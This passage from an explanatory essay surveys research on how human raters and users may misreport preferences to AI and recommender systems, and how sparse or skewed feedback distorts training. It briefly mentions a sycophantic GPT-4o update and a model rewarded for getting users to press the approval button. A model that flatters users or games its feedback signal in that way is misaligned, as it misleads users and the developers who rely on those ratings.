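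The result describes a limit in which each rater always makes the same choice between the same two answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who scores one answer a point higher than the other picks it only 73% of the time. If she supplies 1% of the labels, picking it every time makes the model give that answer about 0.27 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always helps her a little more, and that her gain is proportional to her share of the data.

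It seems odd to call this lying. Most people would consider a rater honest if she slightly prefers formal answers and chooses them every time. Her choices count as exaggeration only because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of her preference from how consistently she chooses.

If every rater always picks their favourite, though, the developer loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 raters who prefer formal answers prefer them by only 0.2 points, while the 40 who prefer casual answers prefer them by 2 points. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model answers formally about 38% of the time. If they always pick their favourite, that rises to 60%, even though the raters who want casual answers care ten times as much.

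The two papers are compatible because their raters can do different things. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain in their appendix that Kleine Buening's raters can change how often they choose each answer, and so how strong their preferences seem. In the strategyproof limit, raters can change only which answer they choose.

The developers in the two papers also use the labels differently. Kleine Buening's developer picks a single winner, so a small lie can change the whole result, as it did when the first rater pretended to dislike warmth. A model that copies raters at random would produce each style half the time, because the first rater would vote for the curt style and the second for the balanced one. The first rater would gain nothing by lying about warmth. Training a chatbot hard to earn the highest score probably moves it closer to picking a single winner, which would make the reassuring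 result less relevant.

The papers also agree that strategyproofness can be expensive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The loss is greatest when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. (They measure welfare against a model that answers at random, which is why the fraction can fall even below 1/k.)

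They found much smaller losses when they applied the rule to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. None of the four datasets had the extreme pattern that makes the rule fail. Some of the annotators would still have been worse off than with a model that answered at random, but that was also true under ordinary RLHF and under the rule that maximises total welfare. They treated the recorded choices as honest, so their figures measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule, but not how often people misreport.

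### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage misreporting is to make people pay for the effect their reports have on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers organisations, such as hospitals in the same city or departments of a company, that share one model and split the cost of training it. Each reports its size and preferences, and the provider trains the model to maximise their total welfare, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

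Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer, but values them unequally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite. Sun and colleagues therefore add a charge based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory. In its basic form, the rule charges each participant for the loss its report imposes on everyone else.

Suppose the two raters in the brevity example are hospitals, and each unit of value is worth $100,000. If the first hospital is honest, the provider picks the balanced style, which the second hospital would have chosen alone. The second hospital loses nothing, so the first pays nothing. If the first hospital lies and gets the curt style, it gains $25,000 but has to pay the $50,000 that the second hospital loses. If the first hospital really valued the curt style at $60,000 more than the balanced one, it would report this honestly,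 pay the $50,000 and still gain $10,000. The curt style would then be better for the two hospitals together.

Sun and colleagues prove that under their version of the charge, honesty is each group's best choice, whatever the others do. They also prove that honesty remains nearly the best choice when the provider measures preferences with some error. The charge also gives groups no reason to overstate their size.

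The arrangement makes sense for customers who already pay for a model, but annotators would be as unlikely to accept it as the entry fees discussed earlier. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical for this kind of problem.

### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by changing how much each rater counts. A rater reports the probability that answer A is better than answer B, and the company takes a weighted average of the reports. After releasing the model, it learns which answer customers actually preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

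1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how quickly her record affects her weight.

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she reports 100% to pull the average toward A, it is 0.30. With α at 0.1, she would have about 1.6 times as much weight after 50 rounds if she reported honestly than if she exaggerated. The rule works because squared error is a proper scoring rule, like the ones used in peer prediction.

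Hao and Duan prove that, with a suitable α, the weighted average eventually does about as well as the most accurate rater would have alone. A simple average never does, because it always gives bad raters as much weight as good ones. The researchers tested the scheme on simulated raters whose preferences they generated at random.

Hao and Duan also prove that the median is *not* truthful under their assumptions. This differs from the opening example because their raters want something else. The rater with an ideal of 0.7 cares about the final setting, while Hao and Duan's raters want their own reports to count, so under a median rule they would all try to guess the middle report.

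That assumption is also the scheme's main weakness. Someone who wants to change the model gains little from influence she never uses, so she could answer routine questions honestly for months and then, when her weight is high, lie on the few topics she cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the related criticism that real raters would care about how the model behaves, not just about the estimate of people's preferences.

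The scheme also rewards raters for predicting what customers will like. Like bonuses for agreement, it therefore doesn't suit a company that wants raters to represent a divided public. If customers favor flattering answers, raters who predict this will gain influence.

### When lying has a cost of its own

People may also be honest because a lie would affect their own lives. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people do a task and then acts to benefit them all. Each person can exaggerate when showing the robot what she wants. The researchers prove that the robot faces the same obstacle as a voting rule, and they give a quick way to calculate the best exaggeration against a common learning method. For N people, it is roughly

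N × (own ideal) − (sum of what the others show).

In the opening example this gives 3 × 0.7 − (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.3, the report that the scale didn't allow.

But the demonstration may be real work whose results affect the person directly. Fickinger and colleagues give these direct results a weight of β relative to what the robot later does for the person. If β is large enough, honesty is everyone's best choice under any rule. Even a moderate β helps. In an election with three voters, three candidates and ties broken at random, a third of the possible preferences give a voter reason to take the others' votes into account when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

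Suppose the third rater in the opening example has to spend a trial period using the setting she reports. Exaggerating by 0.1 moves the shared setting about 0.03 towards her ideal but moves her trial setting 0.1 away from it. If she cares more than a third as much about the trial as about the shared setting, she should be honest. With 1,000 raters, caring a thousandth as much would be enough.

This protection is stronger for users than for annotators, because users are affected by the answers they ask for, while annotators rarely have any use for the answers they label. Users may still give up something now to influence their own recommendations, as a later section describes.

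### Would a paid annotator bother?

An annotator who supplies 1% of the labels has little influence on the model. If she prefers one kind of answer by a point and always chooses it, she makes that answer about 0.27 percentage points more common. With 0.1% of the labels, she makes it about 0.027 percentage points more common. If she cares only about her own use of the chatbot, she would hardly notice the change, and even a small risk of losing her job would outweigh the benefit.

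She might care what the model tells other people, though. If it answers a political question ten million times, a change of 0.27 percentage points affects 27,000 answers. People often vote in large elections despite similar odds of changing the result, because they care about the effect on everyone. Misreporting also takes no more effort than honesty once she has read both answers.

Her share of the labels on a particular topic matters more than her share of the whole dataset. Someone who provides 1% of all labels might provide a third of those on Finnish politics, if few of her colleagues read Finnish. Annotators who share a political view could also push in the same direction without arranging it. (People who pose as many raters at once raise a different problem, covered later.)

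The usual checks would probably miss her. She would pass golden questions on other subjects, and if she lied the same way every time, she would also pass a self-consistency check. Comparing her answers with those of an expert on the topic might reveal a difference, but a rater who sincerely held a minority view could differ from the expert in the same way.

Evidence that annotators misreport their preferences to influence the model is much weaker than the theory. Rawat only suggests that labelers may be ideologically motivated. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the motive, and cite research on chatbots' political leanings to argue that raters may have reason to manipulate their feedback. Honest labels from an unrepresentative group could produce the same leanings, so they don't show that anyone lied. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and interpret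 this as an attempt to gain influence, but the forecasters may just want to avoid complaints about unexpected rain.

The closest example to a real case in these papers is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the people who talked to it. A group of pranksters trained it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for the sender. Tay shows that some people will deliberately corrupt a shared model when doing so is easy and has no consequences for them. But the pranksters were anonymous and could send as many messages as they liked, so we can't infer much from this case about annotators who rate a fixed batch of comparisons and could lose their jobs.

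Researchers could test the motive more directly by giving two groups of annotators the same politically sensitive comparisons. They would tell one group that their labels will train a popular chatbot, and the other that nobody will use their labels for training. If annotators misreport to steer the model, the first group's labels should be more one-sided, particularly among people with strong views. The researchers would also have to measure how carefully each group read the answers, because people may take more care when they think their work matters.

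## Why do few users give feedback, and how does that skew it?

Paid annotators have to submit a label to get paid, even if it's a careless one, but users can leave without rating a response, and nearly all of them do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. Every response came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers pressed one on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

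### Ratings as a public good

Suppose that rating an answer takes 5 cents' worth of a user's time and makes the system a tenth of a cent more valuable to each of its 10,000 users. The rating is worth $10 in all, 200 times what it costs. But the user who gives it receives only a tenth of a cent, so she is 4.9 cents worse off. Every other user faces the same choice, so nobody rates anything.

Economists call such a rating a *public good*, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Market for Evaluations*, made this argument about online evaluations in general and concluded that people would probably supply too few. They proposed a computerised market with prices and subsidies to correct this. They also pointed out that the right number of evaluations depends on what the early ones reveal. If the first 20 users all report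 that a feature crashes, another report adds almost nothing, but if they disagree, the next one may add a lot.

Some people do rate, so the prediction that nobody will is too strong. A user who cares about strangers' gains only 0.5% as much as her own would value that $10 at 5 cents and break even. Others may enjoy rating or benefit from it themselves.

Harper, Li and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, tried to separate these motives on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. In their model, a user's payoff is

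benefit from better recommendations + enjoyment of rating + enjoyment of the rest of the site − cost of rating.

A MovieLens user keeps much more of the benefit than the user in the first example, because the site learns her taste from her own ratings. Her best number of ratings is

(βγ / (c − f))^(1 / (1 − β)).

Here γ is the value she puts on good recommendations, c is the effort of rating one film, and f is her enjoyment of rating it. β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for people with unusual tastes. The formula assumes that the site already has so many ratings that more from other people would not improve her recommendations.

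If β is ½, γ is $1 and each rating costs 5 cents, a user who takes no pleasure in rating stops at 100 films. A user who gets 2.5 cents' worth of enjoyment from each rating stops at 400. If the enjoyment covers the whole cost, she has no reason to stop until she runs out of films.

Harper and colleagues fitted the model to survey answers and usage records from 356 users. The model explained 34% of the variation in how much they rated. Users who found that rating took more effort had rated fewer films, while those who enjoyed it or had unusual tastes had rated more. How much users valued better recommendations made no statistically detectable difference, although 92% named recommendations among their top three reasons for using the site.

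The result for enjoyment is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured enjoyment partly by how often people came to the site to rate films, which is very close to what they were trying to explain. They also struggled to measure the value of recommendations, because many users wouldn't put a price on a free service. Half of the participants had rated more than 550 films, so the study provides little evidence about people who rarely rate.

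### How silence distorts the result

Missing ratings do more harm when the users who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users do. The company receives 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, which gives an approval rate of 47% even though 90% of users are satisfied.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

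observed odds = true odds × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users).

Multiplying the true odds of 9 to 1 by one tenth gives 0.9 to 1. A larger audience doesn't correct the skew, since a million users would produce 9,000 positive ratings and 10,000 negative ones.

If the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users don't change, observed approval moves in the same direction as true satisfaction, though not by the same amount. When true satisfaction falls from 90% to 80%, for example, observed approval falls from 47% to 29%. But an update can also change who responds. If a friendlier tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to press the button, approval rises from 47% to 64% even though no more users are satisfied. A company that trains on the ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update described earlier, would then reward the model for getting people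 to press the button.

Feedback can skew positive as well as negative. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) cites several studies in which unpaid reviews in online marketplaces lean positive. Satisfied customers can be more willing to post, and some customers fear that a seller who can review them back will retaliate.

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude are mostly positive too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on two sets of 42,857 ratings each, of which 75.7% were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The paper warns that these users chose to respond and may differ from the rest. The ratings alone can't show how many users were really satisfied. By the odds rule, if 95% were, the October figure would mean that dissatisfied users were about six times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If only 60% were, satisfied users would have been about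 twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones.

Users' messages, by contrast, seem to contain more criticism than praise. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of the developers' prompts, reasoning that a follow-up prompt often reacts to the previous answer. It rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users have to explain what was wrong to get a better answer but gain nothing from giving praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

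Reading prompts in this way gave Nam and colleagues more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons did. The method isn't very precise, matching human judgments about 75% of the time. It also misses users who leave after one question, happy or not, as happened in a third of the conversations.

### Who responds to AI systems?

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They were looking for people who had given feedback, and 76% of the sample had used the thumbs buttons. Of those, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% that Nam and colleagues measured, even though they studied a different product and rating once in a session is different from rating every answer. People who answer surveys about feedback are presumably more willing than most to give it, and they may also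 overestimate how often they do.

The survey is more useful for comparing kinds of user. Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. More than three quarters of the sample were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general, or even those who give feedback.

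The main reason commenters gave most often was to "contribute to AI development", which sounds like a willingness to provide a public good. Concern about the social or ethical effects of an answer was the least common of the listed reasons. So a company that relied on these comments would hear a lot about bugs and performance but rather little about bias.

Among the 78 people who hadn't used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (35%). Effort seems to have been less of an obstacle, because 95% of those who had used the features found them easy. The public-goods model leaves out this lack of awareness, since it assumes that users who don't rate know they can and choose not to.

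Response rates can be far higher when people have agreed to take part in a trial. According to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people who tested an AI agent for analysing genetic data gave feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5%. The share of conversations covered may be even higher, because one piece of feedback could cover several. At Google, only 2% of conversations received a rating. The trial group was tiny and its members presumably knew that the researchers wanted their opinion, but the result shows that people will routinely rate an AI system under the right conditions.

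### The effort of explaining what you want

Users also give feedback when they tell a chatbot to try again with a drier tone or fewer adjectives. This feedback benefits the user immediately, so the public-goods problem mostly disappears, but giving it still takes effort.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who knows exactly what she wants. The AI knows how tastes vary across the population, but not where she falls. If she says nothing, it produces the output that suits the average person. The more precisely she describes her taste, the closer the output gets, but a perfect description would take infinite effort. She chooses how much to explain so as to minimise

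(distance between the output and what she wants)² + λ × (information she provides),

where λ is the cost of explaining. She can also do the job herself at a fixed cost and get exactly what she wants.

Suppose people are using an AI to write letters of complaint, and the bluntness they prefer averages 50 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 10. For a user, writing the letter without the AI is as unwelcome as getting one that is 10 points from the bluntness she prefers. Giving enough feedback to halve the AI's uncertainty about her taste (measured as variance) is as unwelcome as getting a letter that is 6 points off. The table shows what four users do, calculated from Castro and colleagues' formulas.

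| Preferred bluntness | What the user does | Average bluntness of her letter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Accepts the AI's first version | 50 | 0 |
| 58 | Accepts the AI's first version | 50 | 8 |
| 62 | Explains what she wants | 57 | 7 |
| 70 | Writes it herself | 70 | 0 |

When the options take this much effort, about 61% of users accept the first version, 24% explain what they want, and 15% write their own. Users with moderately unusual tastes, like the one who wanted 58, end up with the largest errors. Her taste is far enough from the average that she loses something by accepting the first version, but not far enough for explaining to be worth the effort.

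The letters vary less than the preferences of the people who asked for them, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 instead of 10. It would fall to about 7 if everyone had to use the AI. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than preferences, and that the gap grows as explaining those preferences takes more effort. This happens even though their AI has perfect information about the population and every user behaves sensibly.

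For a company collecting feedback, the user who wanted 58 and the one who wanted 50 look identical, because both took the first version without comment. A company that treats acceptance as approval will think its default suits more people than it does. The explanations it receives have the opposite bias, since they come only from users with less common tastes. (MovieLens users with unusual tastes also rated more.)

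Training the next model on the accepted letters would narrow the range further. Castro and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of such training eventually leave only one kind of output if everyone uses the AI, explaining what they want never takes less effort, and everyone's taste lies within some fixed distance of the average. People who still do the work themselves prevent this by putting variety back into the data.

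The evidence for the model is indirect. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which short stories written with AI help were more similar to each other than stories written without it. This result fits the model, but the writers may just have liked the AI's ideas. The model also leaves out users who discover what they want only by seeing a draft, which may make it easier for them to explain.

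It does suggest a way to get both more and better feedback. Saved instructions, voice input and similar features lower λ, so users with moderately unusual tastes start to explain themselves, and users who already did so say more. They do it for their own benefit, so the company doesn't have to appeal to their public spirit. But a user who knows that the system remembers her may also start acting to influence its later answers, as the next section discusses.

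### Paying for reviews

Avery and colleagues' theory suggests paying people to evaluate things. Fradkin and Holtz analysed a test of this that Airbnb ran between 2014 and 2016 on about 655,000 listings with no reviews yet. If a guest hadn't written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review.

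The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.1%, so roughly two thirds of the coupons went to guests who would have written a review after a plain reminder. The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change what those guests wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. This is consistent with guests who had mediocre stays usually not leaving reviews, so by this measure the coupon made the reviews more representative.

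But each paid review was less informative, because it was less closely related to how good the stay had been. Guests who reviewed for a coupon had had worse stays than unpaid guests who gave the same star rating. The extra reviews didn't increase nights sold or detectably raise revenue. Later guests at those listings went on to use Airbnb less, which suggests that some had booked places that suited them worse.

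The coupon's disappointing results were partly specific to Airbnb. Most of these listings soon got reviews from other guests anyway, and the site rounded average ratings to the nearest half star and hid them until a listing had three reviews. A company with no feedback at all on some feature might gain more from a coupon. But the coupon had the same weakness as a flat fee for annotators, because it rewarded guests for submitting a review regardless of how much thought they gave it.

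### Thanking people and showing them the benefit

Recognition is a cheaper incentive than coupons. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Over four months in 2022, the team gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and compared what 22,856 users did next. Within four weeks, 28.8% of users given an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest. The share who had answered someone else's question was 18.4%, compared with 16.3% of the rest. A second upvote made no difference.

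These effects are small in absolute terms, with about one extra person answering for every 48 who got an upvote. The effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks, but the effect on asking had faded by then. Wachs and colleagues think much of the effect on answering came from the help people received. An upvote makes a question more visible and so more likely to get an answer, and people who have been helped seem more willing to help others.

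The experiment measured whether people contributed again, so it shows that they contributed more, but not whether their contributions were good. Recognition can also narrow what people contribute. Wachs and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which users who received an award posted more, but their posts also became more like the one that had earned it. Chatbot feedback also differs in that other users can't see a thumbs-up or reply to it. A company could thank people for ratings, but that wouldn't provide the interaction with other users, which seems to be the part of the Stack Overflow effect that lasted.

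Users might also respond more if they could see what their ratings achieve, which they mostly can't at present. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, only 11% of the people who had written comments to OpenAI reported hearing back. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback tools in 32 AI products with help from staff at eBay. Common faults included buttons that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users would get out of responding.

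Making the buttons easier to find should raise the number of ratings, since many people didn't know they existed. It is less clear whether showing people how they help others would do the same. Harper and colleagues expected this to be especially effective, but after their study they thought it might work better to make rating more fun, with games and better tools for keeping lists of films. They didn't test either idea, and a game could easily encourage people to rate films they barely remember.

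### Correcting for the people who stay silent

A company can also adjust the numbers without trying to change what users do. In the example of 1,000 users, dividing the 9 positive ratings by their 1% response rate and the 10 negative ones by their 10% response rate gives the true counts of 900 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users. But the company doesn't know those response rates, and to calculate them it would have to know how satisfied the silent users are.

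The company does know other things about its users, such as how often they use the product. If daily users make up 20% of all users but supply 60% of the ratings, the company can weight each of their ratings by one third and everyone else's by two. This corrects for daily users rating more often. It doesn't help if dissatisfied users within each group respond more often than satisfied ones, as they may well do.

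Complaints on social media are even harder to adjust for skew. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that public complaints helped to expose the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but that sycophancy is easy to show in a funny screenshot. Complaints about a duller fault that affects a small group may never spread. They propose a permanent channel for reporting problems with a particular AI system, run by an organisation that looks for patterns across the reports. This could reveal faults nobody had thought to test for. To say how common a fault is, the organisation would also need to know how many people used the system and how they used it.

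The most reliable way to correct the skew is to get answers from some of the users who didn't respond. With 19 ratings from 1,000 users, a company that assumes nothing about the other 981 can conclude only that between 0.9% and 99% of users are satisfied. If 86.5% of the 1,000 had responded, as in the genetics trial, and 90% of those responses were positive, the range would shrink to between 78% and 91%.

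Reaching that many users is expensive, but a company doesn't need to. If it picks 200 users at random and persuades all of them to answer, its estimate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the truth. Volunteered ratings can't guarantee that accuracy, however many there are. Paying the selected users is a better use of money than offering payment to anyone who responds, because the company chooses whose answers it gets. It would still have to check that they answered with some care.

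## Do users change their behaviour to steer systems that learn from them?

When a music service learns from what people play, playing a song also affects which songs the service will offer later. A user who knows this has a reason to skip a song she likes, or play one she doesn't, to influence what it recommends.

Suppose she likes one sugary pop song but not the genre. Playing it today gives her 10 cents' worth of enjoyment, but the service then adds similar songs to tomorrow's playlist, which will be worth 50 cents to her instead of 70. She does better to skip the song if

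c < δ × G.

Here c is the enjoyment she gives up today, G is the improvement in tomorrow's playlist, and δ is her patience, the value she puts today on one cent's worth of enjoyment tomorrow. With a cost of 10 cents and a gain of 20, she skips the song if δ is above one half. If the gain recurs every day from tomorrow on, it is worth G × δ/(1 − δ) in total, and she skips the song if

δ > c / (c + G),

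which in this case is one third. If skipping has only a one in four chance of changing her recommendations, the expected gain falls to 5 cents a day and she needs a δ above two thirds.

A user who pretends to dislike a song to steer her recommendations gets the whole benefit because the recommendations are hers alone, whereas an annotator who misreports to influence a shared model changes it only slightly. However, the service then has a false record of the user's taste.

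### What people with unusual tastes give up

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this behaviour as a *signalling game*, in which one side knows something that the other doesn't and chooses its actions partly to reveal it. First, the service commits to a policy, a rule that turns each person's viewing record into later recommendations. It then shows new users a mixture of content and learns about them from what they choose to watch. Finally, it assigns each user one type of content. The service has the same goals as its users, so any harm comes from misunderstanding rather than a conflict of interest.

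One of their examples has three types of content, which we can call football, comedy and birdwatching. Majority users like all the football videos, 90% of the comedy and none of the birdwatching. Minority users like 90% of the comedy, 90% of the birdwatching and none of the football. While the service is learning, each user sees about one video on average. The service then shows birdwatching to anyone who watched a birdwatching video or watched nothing, and football to everyone else.

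Under this policy, a birdwatcher who watches whatever she likes has a 19% chance of being recommended football, because she may watch a comedy before she has come across any birdwatching. Skipping all comedy removes that risk. If each video she enjoys is worth one point, she loses 0.3 points on average by skipping comedy. If she gives the later recommendations twice the weight of the learning phase, as in the paper, she gains about 0.35 points, so she gives up comedy.

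Her choice makes things harder for other birdwatchers. When everyone watches what they like, watching comedy doesn't show which group a viewer belongs to, because both groups like it equally. Once birdwatchers avoid it, anyone who watches it looks like a football fan. A service that assumes people watch what they like will also infer that birdwatchers dislike comedy, so it has no reason to try showing comedy to everyone. Doing so would please both groups 90% of the time and give nobody a reason to skip anything. Birdwatchers would be as happy with it as with the recommendations they gave up comedy to get.

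Haupt and colleagues also describe minority users watching niche videos they don't like to look more typical of their group. In the example, this gains them nothing because someone who skips all comedy is already certain to get birdwatching. It could help under a policy that required at least one birdwatching video. They prove that with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the whole group stopped. Exaggeration leads the service to expect more extreme viewing from everyone in the group.

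They suggest three remedies. The service could ignore views of content that everybody likes and tell users so, like an automatic incognito mode. Birdwatchers could then watch comedy without affecting their recommendations, but the service would have less information about them. It could also treat minorities as larger than they appear in its data, at the risk of giving some majority users the wrong content. Or it could choose videos for the learning phase that people enjoy and that separate the groups more clearly.

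Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. About 60% said they did something to influence what TikTok showed them. For instance, 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end even when they were uninteresting.

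Much of this takes little effort, and someone who watches what she wants to see more of may just be watching what she likes. The answers to another question are better evidence that people give something up. When asked about a private mode that TikTok wouldn't learn from, nine people said they would watch things they now avoid for fear of filling their feed with similar videos, and nine said they would explore more. Another ten said they would watch content they don't want to be associated with, which may have more to do with embarrassment than with recommendations. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and what people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do.

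### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) observed behaviour directly in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They reasoned that a strategic user's behaviour should depend on what she believes about the algorithm and on whether she expects recommendations later, while someone who simply reacts to each song should behave the same way regardless.

The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained in the analysis. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. At the start, the researchers told half of them that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now pay more attention to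 likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. They told the rest neither. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

In the second session, people who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard that listening time mattered. Compared with people who got no information, the first group gave about three more likes and dislikes on average, and the second group gave about three fewer. There was only weak evidence that the information changed how people divided their listening time between songs.

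Expecting recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. The skipping is closer to the sacrifice in the theory, because pressing "like" takes almost no effort, while moving on quickly may mean giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted can't fully explain the results. People who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. People who expected recommendations were more active even when they had no information about the algorithm.

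The researchers found no strong evidence that telling participants which buttons count had more effect on those who expected recommendations. It should have, if people press buttons to get better recommendations. The researchers suggest that people already assume likes matter most and use them more whenever they have something to gain. Alternatively, some participants may have followed the hint just to be helpful, in which case the gap between 11.7 and 6.4 overstates how strategic they were.

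Younger and older participants used different methods, though neither group was consistently more strategic. Expecting recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older people, who relied more on the other controls. Frequent users of music services also changed their behaviour more than occasional users, perhaps because they had more to gain from good recommendations.

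Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One participant said that during the study they had liked a Blink-182 song they hated, in order to hear similar bands. About 47% of the answers described clearly strategic behaviour outside the study. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts.

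### Data that fits only one algorithm

If people adapt to an algorithm, their behaviour under it may not show how they would behave under a different one. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry illustrate this in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* with a film service that sorts users into only three types: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything.

Suppose a user likes 80% of horror films and 20% of comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service puts her in the "anything" group and shows her equal numbers of each. She then likes half of what she sees. If she ignores every comedy, even the ones she likes, the service shows her 99% horror, and she likes and clicks on about 79% of the films.

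In this case her strategy also helps the service, which gains from clicks. She makes up for its crude categories by acting like the user it serves best. Cen and colleagues prove that, as long as the algorithm stays the same, strategic behaviour never hurts the service if it and the user place the same value on each outcome. The same holds in some cases where their interests only partly agree. For example, the service may gain from every click, while the user gains from clicking on films she likes and loses from clicking on ones she dislikes.

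The user's strategy can mislead the service about the effects of changing its algorithm. Suppose the service considers showing everybody nine comedies for every horror film. This user has never clicked on comedies, so the service predicts that she will click on only 8% of the films. But she would click on 26%, because the new algorithm gives her no reason to ignore the comedies she likes. Cen and colleagues also construct a case in which the service expects a change to reduce clicks, but the change would increase them.

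More data doesn't solve this, because every extra click she makes under the old algorithm follows the same strategy. A more flexible model of users doesn't solve it either. Cen and colleagues prove that predictions can be badly wrong even if the service can describe her current behaviour almost perfectly and the new algorithm is very similar to the old one. More detailed user categories can even make things worse for the service. If a new category matches the way she is acting but comes with recommendations she dislikes, she has to act even less naturally, and the service may lose clicks.

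Test results can mislead in the same way. A new algorithm might get more likes in a trial because users prefer its recommendations, or because they dislike them and are working harder to change them. The experimental paper points out that a service can't tell which from the number of likes alone.

These problems disappear when users simply react to each item. Cen and colleagues therefore recommend designing algorithms that give people no reason to be strategic and that guarantee them some minimum benefit. A service could let users choose between several algorithms or say directly what they want. If the horror fan could ask for mostly horror, for instance, she would no longer have to hide her taste for a few comedies.

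### How far ahead does a user have to plan?

In the work discussed so far, users know what they want and act accordingly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers people who decide deliberately whether to start something but stop on impulse. A service that maximises viewing or listening time may then favour content that holds people's attention over content they value more.

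One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but also loves a particular singer, whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 points to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. The singer's songs keep her listening for longer, so the service gains more from playing them. Most other listeners prefer the singer. She can show that she is different by refusing the singer's songs, but each refusal gives her 0 points at that moment instead of 8.

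In this simple case one refusal is enough, because the other listeners never refuse. If she looks ahead five songs, refusing the first and then hearing four calm ones gives her 40 points, the same as accepting five of the singer's songs. She therefore needs to look more than five songs ahead. In general, her planning horizon must be longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of the content she really wants and r_a is the value of the tempting alternative. With patience δ, her horizon is 1/(1 − δ), so five songs corresponds to a δ of 0.8. If she doesn't plan that far ahead, she accepts the singer's songs and the service keeps playing them. The threshold applies only when too few listeners share her preference. If enough of them do, the service starts with calm music and she has nothing to correct.

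Shirali then adds a button that lets her show she isn't interested, at a small cost in effort. Pressing it identifies her as someone who wants calm music, so she no longer has to refuse every song by the singer. Suppose those songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones. The service will still prefer to play her calm music as long as she accepts the singer's songs a little less than half the time. The required horizon falls to

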